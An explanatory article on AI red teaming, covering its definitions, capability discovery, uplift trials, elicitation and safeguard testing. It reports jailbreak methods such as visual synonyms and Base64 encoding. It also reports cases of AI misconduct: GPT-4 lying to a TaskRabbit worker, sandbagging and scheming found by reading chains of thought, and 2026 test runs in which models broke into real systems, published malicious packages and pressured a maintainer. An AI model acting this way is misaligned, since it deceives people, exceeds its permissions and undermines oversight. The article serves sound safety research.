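# Red teaming for AI systems: the range of activities the term covers

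## What does "red teaming" mean when it is said of AI?

Red teaming an AI system means making a structured effort to find its flaws, harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities, usually by acting as an adversary would. Companies do it before they release a new model, governments have put it into policy documents, and researchers publish ways of automating it. The term covers quite different kinds of work. A biologist who spends an afternoon asking an unreleased chatbot about cell cultures may be red teaming it, and so may an engineer who runs a script overnight to send it thousands of hostile prompts. A reader who knows only that a company "red teamed" its model therefore cannot tell what the work involved.

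### From war games to language models

The name comes from military exercises. American planners in the Cold War ran simulations in which a blue team played the home side and a red team played the enemy. A 2023 article from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, traces the term's popularity in the United States to those games. In one of them, a classified Pentagon game about the Vietnam War, Sigma II-64, the red team at times had separate groups playing China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union.

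Computer security borrowed the idea. A red team tries to break into an organisation's network or building at the organisation's request, while a blue team defends it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The stated purpose is to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work in practice. The target is therefore the whole organisation, including the people responsible for noticing an alarm and acting on it.

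AI developers took the term from computer security and changed most of its meaning. The target is now usually a language model or a product that contains one. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *model*, the trained algorithm that turns an input into an output, from a *system*, which is one or more models together with the data, hardware, software and interface around them. A customer-service chatbot is a system, and the language model that writes its replies is one component. The distinction matters because many *safeguards*, meaning anything a developer adds to prevent harm, are outside the model. Training can teach a model to refuse certain requests, but a filter on incoming messages or a team that bans abusive accounts is part of the system, and nobody can test either by probing the model alone.

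The goal also differs from that of a network intruder, who wants to get in. An AI tester usually has access from the start and wants the model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. Testers call a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards a *jailbreak*, and it may be just a few sentences of ordinary English. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-teaming competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. CSET describes challenges such as getting a model to reveal a fake credit card number or to state a wrong answer to a maths problem with confidence, which is a product fault but not a break-in.

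Some companies' red teaming still reflects the older meaning. CSET points to Google, whose AI red team also rehearses stealing a model and planting backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves), and to NVIDIA, which looks for attacks at every stage of an AI system's development. Prompting gets most of the attention partly because anyone can try it.

In AI red teaming, secrecy applies more to the results than to the exercise itself. A network red team often works without the knowledge of most of the staff, because people who expect an attack may not respond as they normally would. AI developers generally invite their testers and tell them what the model can do, which safeguards it has and how to report their findings. Those findings may then stay private. When OpenAI advertised its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts, in 2023, it said that members would work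 under non-disclosure agreements. It added that it had published many earlier findings in blog posts and in *system cards*, the reports that a developer releases with a model on its abilities, risks and tests.

Another borrowed term is the *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what resources and access they have. A war game's scenario supplies the enemy, but in AI somebody has to choose one. Ahmad and colleagues suggest starting from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The choice affects the rest of the work, because safeguards that stop a bored teenager may do nothing to slow a state weapons programme. Ahmad and colleagues call a single red-teaming effort with a set scope a *campaign*.

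### The official definitions

The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 mentions red-teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The order defined it as organised testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developers taking part. It added that dedicated teams do most of this work, using adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. This definition is broad, because looking for "limitations" would include nearly any test of what a model gets wrong.

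President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but part of its definition remains in use. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* repeats the order's first sentence and omits the second, which contains the adversarial element. The wording comes from Special Publication 800-218A, guidance on secure software development that NIST wrote to support the order and issued in July 2024. NIST still listed that publication as final in March 2026. So the United States has a current official definition, though only in guidance, and read literally it covers a tester who never imitates an attacker. The same glossary defines an ordinary red team almost entirely in terms of imitating an attacker.

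The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7: Red teaming*, whose planned contents include definitions and terminology. They registered the project in April 2025, and DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a project in August 2026.

Other organisations have written their own definitions, some of which conflict. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the practice as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". Read literally, this excludes a company's own red team, whereas the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, writes that internally appointed groups typically do the red teaming.

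Even documents from the same company describe red teaming differently. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes it as a structured process of probing for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. It credits this definition to *AI Red Teaming* (2023), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for software developers online in August 2026, describes the use of adversarial test cases to uncover unsafe, insecure or rule-breaking behaviour. This later description mostly leaves out testing simply to find out what a model can do, which the earlier one allows for.

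### Four activities under one name

In a footnote to its 2023 call for testers, OpenAI noted that people had used "red teaming" for "a broad range of risk assessment methods for AI systems". Its examples were "qualitative capability discovery, stress testing of mitigations, automated red teaming using language models", and feedback on the scale of risk that a particular vulnerability poses. ("Mitigations" here means safeguards.) The list ends in "etc.", so OpenAI did not mean it to be complete.

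The footnote does little more than name the activities. The table below adds detail by matching each one to the kinds of model access that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

| Activity | Question | Version of the system it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability discovery | What can this model do that nobody has a test for yet? | An early version with few safeguards or none | Written observations, sample conversations, ideas for new tests |
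| Stress testing of safeguards | Can somebody get past the protections? | A version with its safeguards switched on, ideally the whole product | Jailbreaks that worked, and gaps for the developer to close |
| Automated red teaming | How often do attacks succeed over thousands of tries? | Any version that a program can query in bulk | A large set of attacks with graded replies, and a success rate |
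| Feedback on scale of risk | How much harm could this weakness do? | The finding itself, set against the product as users will meet it | A rating, with the expert's reasons |

One example is a chatbot that can explain laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions that biologists follow to grow cells or copy DNA. Ahmad and colleagues report a similar real case, in which scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models, released in 2024, could develop protocols for biological experiments and how they performed on laboratory safety.

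For capability discovery, biologists test an early version of a chatbot with loose instructions. They ask for protocols they know by heart and look for wrong quantities or missing steps. Then they try harder things, such as asking why an experiment failed. None of this involves attacking the chatbot. If it is good at troubleshooting, the developer needs to know, because honest customers will want that help and so will anyone trying to grow something dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a raw model, before the later training that makes it helpful, is harder to use and generally does not show the full extent of what it could do. If a biologist finds an early version clumsy, the reason may be that its training is unfinished.

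Suppose the developer now decides that the chatbot should explain routine protocols and refuse those involving dangerous organisms. It trains the model to refuse and adds a *classifier*, a separate AI system that labels messages as harmful or harmless. Stress testing then begins, with testers trying to obtain a forbidden protocol anyway, perhaps by disguising the purpose of a request. In a documented case from image generation, red teamers working on OpenAI's DALL-E systems found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past the defences by using "visual synonyms", innocuous things that look like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened those defences before it released the system.

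Human testers might find a dozen tricks that work on the protocol chatbot. Automated red teaming can expand these into thousands of attempts. Another language model writes variations, a program sends them, and a classifier grades the replies. Ahmad and colleagues call this combination of human-written prompts and automated testing a mixed method. It measures the share of attempts that produced a forbidden protocol, but the accuracy of that figure depends on the classifier. A classifier trained to spot forbidden topics may not detect that a protocol would fail in the lab.

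Somebody therefore has to judge how much risk a leaked protocol adds. A microbiologist checks whether it is accurate, whether it skips the difficult part, and whether a textbook would have provided the same information. OpenAI told NIST in 2024 that an AI system's contribution to risk should be measured as a change from a baseline, such as what people can already find on the internet. The tester then rates the protocol on a simple scale, such as low to high, and explains the rating. A protocol that appears in every undergraduate manual would rate low even if it took an ingenious jailbreak to extract it.

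Of these four, capability discovery and stress testing are aims, while automation is a method that can serve either. Ahmad and colleagues also class automation as a method, alongside manual testing. Rating the risk is a judgement on existing findings, and a weaker one than the word "rating" suggests. The microbiologist's "high", for example, is an informed opinion. In its reply to NIST, OpenAI wrote that red teaming does not provide enough information to quantify how severe a risk is, or how likely a model is to produce harmful content.

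### Khlaaf's objection

A company could do any one of these things to the protocol chatbot and truthfully say it had red teamed the system. Before the executive order, Heidy Khlaaf had already argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, that AI researchers had taken terms from older engineering fields without keeping their meanings.

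Her argument rests on the difference between security, which protects a system from hostile people and conditions, and safety, which protects people, property and the natural environment from the system. A red-team exercise in computer security tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. Researchers who "red team" a language model, she writes, probe it for harmful outputs and update it afterwards. They are exploring what harm the model might do, which is a safety question, rather than measuring how ready it is to resist an attack in progress. Safety engineers already call this kind of work boundary or stress testing, in which testers feed a system inputs at the edge of what it was built for and watch how it fails.

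Khlaaf argues that the wording matters because "red teaming" carries the reputation of an established discipline, and a buyer or an official who hears it may assume the same rigour. The result is what she calls "a false sense of assurance and safety". Her larger objection is about method. Safety engineers assess a machine for a defined setting, since a self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in the rain. General-purpose chatbots have no such defined setting, and Khlaaf considers their overall risk intractable to assess because there are too many possible uses to examine.

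OpenAI cites Khlaaf in the same footnote that lists the four activities. It wrote that it was working to adopt clearer terminology, as she advised, "especially to avoid false assurances", but it kept the term "red teaming" for simplicity and consistency with the language it had used with its collaborators. OpenAI seems to have stayed with the term for convenience, since its 2024 white paper still has "red teaming" in the title and calls it an "umbrella term".

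One part of the objection has weakened. A chatbot on the market may have monitoring and staff who act on alerts, and a tester who tries to slip past them is doing something a network red team would recognise. But according to the table of access levels in Ahmad and colleagues, only a product already in public use fully includes the measures for detecting and responding to abuse, and pre-release test versions may lack them. OpenAI told NIST that most of its expert red teaming took place before a major release, so much of that testing may have left out the detection and response that a computer-security red team exists to test.

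The point about assurance looks stronger with time. In 2025, CSET observed that people often hear a promise to "red-team this AI model for safety" as a guarantee that the model will be safe afterwards, although the promise describes a measurement. Others have asked whether red teaming is security theatre. The loose definition also matters to lawmakers. CSET warned in 2023 that a testing requirement that used an undefined term would be wide open to interpretation.

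### What practitioners count as red teaming

People in the field have complained for years that the term is vague, and it remains vague. In September 2023 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop to inform the UK government before its AI Safety Summit. The workshop summary, *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023), reported that the AI community used the term loosely and that a shared taxonomy was a crucial first step. It described red teaming as one tool among several and "not a governance mechanism in itself".

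The same summary lists unknown risks among the things red teaming is bad at finding, but Ahmad and colleagues put the discovery of novel risks first among its benefits. They give the example of testers who found that GPT-4o's speech feature would sometimes, unprompted, imitate the voice of the person talking to it. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the two groups had different activities in mind. A team working from a fixed threat model finds roughly the risks the threat model covers, while experts with open-ended instructions can find risks nobody had listed.

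CSET held a workshop in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. They generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, though CSET notes that some red teamers and researchers dispute this, arguing that the term now includes safety testing in which nobody plays an attacker. The participants also acknowledged that no best practices existed. CSET found the distinction between red teaming and *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, particularly unclear, and the first item on OpenAI's list includes some of both.

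*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), the closest look at daily practice, draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it, including company testers, outside contractors, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. Their accounts of the job varied with their employers. A contractor described it in security terms, as "simulating adversarial hackers to discover the problems in networks or systems". A tester inside a technology company said his job was to evaluate how systems and users react. A risk-management expert compared the work to content moderation done in advance. At a large social media platform, a four-person team divided up a list of keywords and kept its discussions to that list.

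The roles of attacker and defender also overlapped. Several interviewees simulated attacks and then recommended the fixes themselves, which is the blue team's job in a traditional exercise. One contractor recalled that leaders at first liked the fake weather disasters his team had got a model to produce, thinking they might do well on social media, but later furiously ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said. Automation is prominent in published research, but these teams made little use of it. Eleven of the red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them.

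The sample was small and mostly young, recruited through social networks and personal referral, and more than half had under a year's experience. It cannot show how common these views are, in China or elsewhere. The problem of definition also came up during recruitment, when Ren and colleagues turned away two people who red teamed AI systems in textile factories because the harm they looked for was substandard cloth and the study was about harm to users.

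*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report based on 26 interviews and on observation at three public red-teaming events, raises the question of whose interests red teaming is supposed to protect, which underlies the dispute over the term. Ren and colleagues asked their interviewees much the same question and got vague, inconsistent answers. One said people who believe what others tell them, another said teenagers, and a third, at a company with a shopping platform, said "only consumers".

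## How do testers find out what a new model can do?

A developer usually has scores from standard tests before anyone outside the company has used its new model, but those scores cover only the abilities that somebody thought to write a test for. Testers look for other abilities through open-ended probing, called capability discovery. This mostly involves experts typing questions into a chat window, reading the answers and deciding what to ask next.

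### How a campaign runs

The company's staff make the first guesses about where the risks are, because they have seen the early test results and know what the training was supposed to improve. They also consider what went wrong with earlier models and how customers will probably use this one. Ahmad and colleagues suggest turning each guess into a question, such as whether the model changes the speed, cost or expertise that a piece of scientific work requires. The company then uses these questions to decide whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misleading or biased images.

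Developers often give the experts a version of the model with few safeguards, because a toxicologist learns very little about what the model can do if it refuses every question about toxins. They also provide a description of its known strengths and weaknesses and some guidance on recording results. In exploratory work they give few other instructions, and the experts try whatever they like. Some of OpenAI's testing tools show several answers to the same prompt side by side, which helps because a model can answer a question well once and badly the next time.

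Each expert saves the prompts and replies, notes the subject area, rates the risk and explains the rating. Staff read the records and revise their guesses about the model. Then another round begins, often on a newer version. Some findings also become automated tests.

### The GPT-4 campaign

In August 2022, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts to test it. More than 50 took part, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, economics, education and healthcare. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that its recruitment probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Open-ended instructions do not remove this bias, because experts who can ask anything still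 tend to ask about what they know.

The experts had found the raw model too hard to use, so much of the work used GPT-4-early, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given minimal safeguards.

The weapons experts found GPT-4 useful mainly as a faster way to do research. They put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases the model saved several hours with no loss of accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use or contained mistakes that would have delayed an attacker, and longer answers were more likely to be wrong. OpenAI concluded that the information would most help people without formal scientific training, though they would presumably also be the worst at spotting the mistakes.

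The cybersecurity contractors were less impressed with GPT-4. It could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was bad at writing programs to exploit them, and it was no better than existing tools at finding a way into a network. It did write realistic phishing emails once a tester gave it background on the target.

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told the Financial Times (2023) that GPT-4, at his prompting, had proposed a molecule with potential as a chemical weapon. The GPT-4 system card reports that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The two accounts may be compatible, because suggesting a molecule is much easier than producing one that works. White had also connected the model to outside sources such as scientific papers. If the model needed those sources to propose the molecule, a test of the chatbot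 alone would have missed the result.

Some findings were harder to classify. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could convert text to and from codes such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Ahmad and colleagues call this encryption, although anyone can reverse Base64 without a key. Still, somebody skimming a conversation would see gibberish, and a filter built for plain English might let it through. OpenAI followed up by testing whether one model could encrypt or compress a passage and another could recover it.

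### The GPT-4o campaign

OpenAI ran a larger campaign for GPT-4o, which can listen and speak. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Ten people tried an early version in single exchanges, and 30 then tested a version with the first safeguards in place. The third and fourth phases had 65 testers each, and in the fourth they held live conversations through the iPhone app, as customers would.

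In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o replied in the user's own voice. OpenAI already knew from studying an earlier system, Voice Engine, that synthetic voices could help fraudsters. But GPT-4o imitated users by accident, with nobody attempting fraud, so a list of attacks to try would probably not have included this behavior.

OpenAI responded by building a classifier that blocks the output if the voice differs from the one the product is supposed to use. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests, but OpenAI warned that it might also cut off some harmless conversations in languages other than English.

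### Anthropic's biology probing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a narrower and deeper campaign in the six months to July 2023. Specialists in biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or accidental outbreaks of disease, spent more than 150 hours testing whether its model could give harmful biological information, including help with biological weapons. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how they started by writing threat models, which meant deciding which information was dangerous, how somebody would combine it, and how accurate it had to be to matter. Doing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information in a row, so a single alarming answer was not enough to show that the model was dangerous.

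The experts worked through a private interface without the safety monitoring that covered Anthropic's public products. They spent part of their time learning to use the model, including how to jailbreak it. They found that it could produce detailed, accurate, expert-level information, rarely in most of the areas they studied but more often in some. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than they could with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" and thought it could become a real danger within two to three years.

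Anthropic's post left out the details as too sensitive, so outsiders had to take its conclusion largely on trust. The evidence its main conclusion most needed was a measurement of how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine, which the post listed among the experiments Anthropic still wanted to run.

### From an expert's impression to a measured difference

*Uplift* is how much more somebody can do with the model than with the tools already available, and the baseline is a search engine. The GPT-4 testers made a rough comparison by timing their research with and without the model. But they were experts who chose their own questions. A novice might have saved more time, or lost a week by believing one of the wrong answers.

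A controlled study replaces the expert's impression with a comparison between groups. Researchers recruit people of similar skill and randomly assign them to attempt the same task with either the model or ordinary resources. Graders, who ideally do not know who had the model, score the results. The difference between the groups' average scores is the estimate of uplift. This estimate applies only to that task and to people like the participants. Researchers also have to know in advance what to measure, so exploration usually comes first.

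Controlled studies and direct probing by experts can leave different impressions of the same model. In March 2025 Anthropic described a small controlled study in which its latest model helped novices somewhat with tasks related to weapons. Even so, the best plan anyone made with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The experts who probed the model directly reached mixed conclusions.

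By 2026 developers were doing both. The biology section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, covers expert red teaming, two uplift trials and automated evaluations. In the virology trial, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people using the model as an *agent*, a system that takes actions through tools. But people with help from Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so a plan can score much better and still not work.

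In the other trial, participants were asked to plan something closer to a catastrophe. No participant produced a plan that the graders considered both credible and much improved by the model, according to *CB Threat Models*, a page from the same unofficial summary. The page also lists the model's weaknesses, including that it over-complicated experiments and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. A test score would not have revealed the over-complicating, but experts notice such things when they read a proposal and see that no competent person would do it that way.

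OpenAI has a similar method but has stopped calling it red teaming. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "subject-matter expert probing" for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks online. Biologists tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, however harmful. They then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI says this differs from red teaming, which it now describes as stress testing of safeguards. A year earlier, the GPT-4o card had listed capability discovery among its red teamers' tasks. Anthropic still calls much the same work red teaming.

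The novice scores in that exercise were experts' guesses about novices. An experienced virologist may have forgotten which steps beginners get stuck on, so only a trial with actual beginners would show whether the guesses were accurate.

The judgements have become harder as the models have improved. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for rare expert talent. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, about three years after the first biology campaign, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the card for the previous version, Mythos 5, it had called its judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced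 attackers. The earlier forecast of two to three years now looks fair.

### Elicitation, and models that hold back

Testing depends on elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly, given it no tools or stopped too soon. If the testing was at fault, a more patient attacker could get a better result than the safety team did.

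Whether testers conclude that a model can do something can depend on how many times they try. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its tries, and each try is independent. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure, but over 50 tries the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker who can recognise the right answer would therefore probably get it by trying repeatedly.

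A negative result can be weak evidence when testers have limited access to a model. In a well-known early test during the GPT-4 campaign, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, checked whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and it answered that it had a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. But ARC could not *fine-tune* the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which OpenAI said had improvements relevant to some of the earlier versions' limits, so the result was only a lower bound on what the released model could do.

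OpenAI went much further in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. An attacker could retrain such a model, so OpenAI retrained it first to estimate how dangerous someone could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its method instead and changed the final procedure after hearing from them.

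More effort does not help in the same way if the model is holding back. *Sandbagging* means that a model deliberately underperforms, or hides what it can do, when it detects a test. In its 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI wrote that it had let some assessors read models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This allowed them to identify cases of sandbagging or scheming that might not have shown up any other way. OpenAI did not say how many cases there were or which were sandbagging, so its account is evidence that some of them were, but not much evidence of how common sandbagging is.

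Sandbagging requires a model to recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, discussed evaluation awareness in a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several parts of the argument weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to consider that record, but testers who have to decide before release don't have it.

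Reading the chain of thought helps only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it sometimes does not. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about attacks it had made during a security test, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of its statements expressed more confidence than its internal state showed. Both results make a clean-looking chain of thought less reassuring, though neither is a case of sandbagging.

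### Letting one model explore another

Human probing is slow, and 50 experts can ask only a limited number of questions. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used a language model to do the exploring. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a second copy of the same model.

The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round the scientist sees a random sample from the archive and proposes a new kind of task, written as a short program with instructions, several examples and a way of scoring the answers. It checks the proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject is doing. The scientist then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. The subject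 attempts each remaining task several times. Tasks it consistently completes go into the archive as capabilities, and those it consistently fails go in as failure modes.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, from Sudoku to legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but got a chain of three arithmetic operations wrong. About a fifth of proposals were still new at the end. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist testing GPT-4o, it came up with 2,873 tasks, many of them odder and more abstract, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo.

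Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks from the GPT-4o run clear and valid. An automated judge's scores mostly matched theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that really were correct with the share of correct answers that were marked correct. A perfect score is 1.) The judge marked slightly too many answers correct, and its scores matched the reviewers' least on tasks they rated very difficult, where a new and dangerous ability would be most likely to show up.

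One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight gives some reason for caution. GPT-4o had to work out a solid object from three flat views, and they present its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. Read literally, though, the front view makes the object seven units tall and the side view makes it five, so no such object exists. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement existing tests, not replace them, which seems right. It tests a wide range of abilities cheaply, but somebody still has to check the interesting finds. The experiments used only single text exchanges with models from 2024, and an agent that works on one problem for a day needs another kind of test.

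### When the tests reached real systems

In July 2026, tests of that kind led to real break-ins. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking an internal test of hacking ability and broke in to get the solutions. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to estimate the most the models could do.

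Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In each case, the model was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and wrongly told that it had no internet access. Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

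In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, since Claude had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

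Those figures complicate the explanation in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which notes that one outside partner built all four tests and attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain. The partner's set-up clearly mattered, but a differently trained model would have done less damage in it.

In the third case, the models had internet access because the testers allowed it, not because of a vendor's mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer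 refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said several cases had come close.

AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access so that it could test the models' full capabilities. These changes improved elicitation but removed protections that would have limited the damage. AISI admitted that it had accepted this trade-off for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered it soon enough.

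Both organisations have changed how they test. AISI now requires a reason for each decision to grant internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". AISI will also check that each task can be solved within the rules, because a faulty prompt had led some of its agents to conclude wrongly that theirs could not. Anthropic thinks that stating which systems were off limits would probably have helped.

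Tighter controls can make tests less accurate, because a sealed and obviously artificial exercise may understate what a model could do against a real network and may miss how it behaves when it is unsure whether the network is real. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and it expects that similar gaps in its testing remain.

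## How are safeguards tested against a determined attacker?

Developers test a model with its safeguards off to find out the most it can do. If the results are worrying, they turn the safeguards back on, and testers measure how much skill, time and money an outsider would need to get past them.

### The layers

Commercial chatbots usually combine refusal training with other safeguards. Classifiers can block the user's message, the model's reply or both, and some newer ones use the model's internal activity as input instead of the text. Companies also monitor accounts, which is slower, and can ban users whose messages keep triggering the classifiers. They can also limit who uses the model, for example by checking identities or offering a less restricted version only to approved researchers.

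*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its member companies' practices, adds an earlier safeguard, filtering dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker can sometimes get around this by pasting the missing information into the conversation.

Testing one layer of safeguards reveals little about how well the whole system resists attack. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of attacks and a classifier on the replies also stops 90%. If the two fail independently, one attack in a hundred gets through both. But a disguise that fools the model may also fool the classifier, and if exactly the same attacks beat both layers, one in ten gets through. Testing a single layer can also overstate the risk. An encoding strange enough to slip past a filter may also stop the model from understanding the question, in which case an attack that gets past the filter in a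 test would achieve nothing against the product.

Some faults are in the connections between layers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that AISI's testers found product settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. No test of the classifiers alone would have found them, since the classifiers may have been working perfectly. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the layers both together and separately, because tests of single layers make it easier to see which part failed.

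*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave out some others, including access controls and monitoring after release. It also points out that a company may sell the same model through several channels with different protections. A test result for one channel may therefore not hold for another.

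### What a test has to specify

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and then decides whether all this is enough. The first step is harder than it looks because the developer has to turn a usage policy into a testable claim. For example, a policy that forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks might become the claim that the safeguards prevent a particular kind of attacker from getting help with a cyberattack.

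For the chatbot that explains laboratory protocols, the threat model might be a lone graduate student with a laptop, some knowledge of biology and no experience of jailbreaking. The testers then need a set of forbidden requests that covers the whole domain, because a filter may recognise famous viruses but miss obscure bacteria. They should also try every request without a jailbreak. If the chatbot answers a request that way, an answer to the same request during an attack is not evidence that the attack worked.

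The testers' skill and budget affect the result more than anything else in the plan. Ten volunteers working over a weekend and two specialists working for a month can reach opposite conclusions about the same product. The testers' access also matters. They may see only what a customer sees, or they may know how the filters work and be allowed to continue after the system would normally have banned them.

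The testers then need to define success before they start. They can't judge a reply by its opening, because a model may refuse and then give the forbidden protocol anyway, or begin with "Certainly!" and give nothing useful. The definition has to specify how much correct, specific detail a reply must contain to count, and what share of the requests must get such a reply.

Finally, the testers report how much time or money the first successful attack took. Reporting only that a system was broken is now almost uninformative, because AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If the testers run out of budget before an attack succeeds, the result is a lower bound. For example, forty hours without a success means that this team, with these methods, would need more than forty hours.

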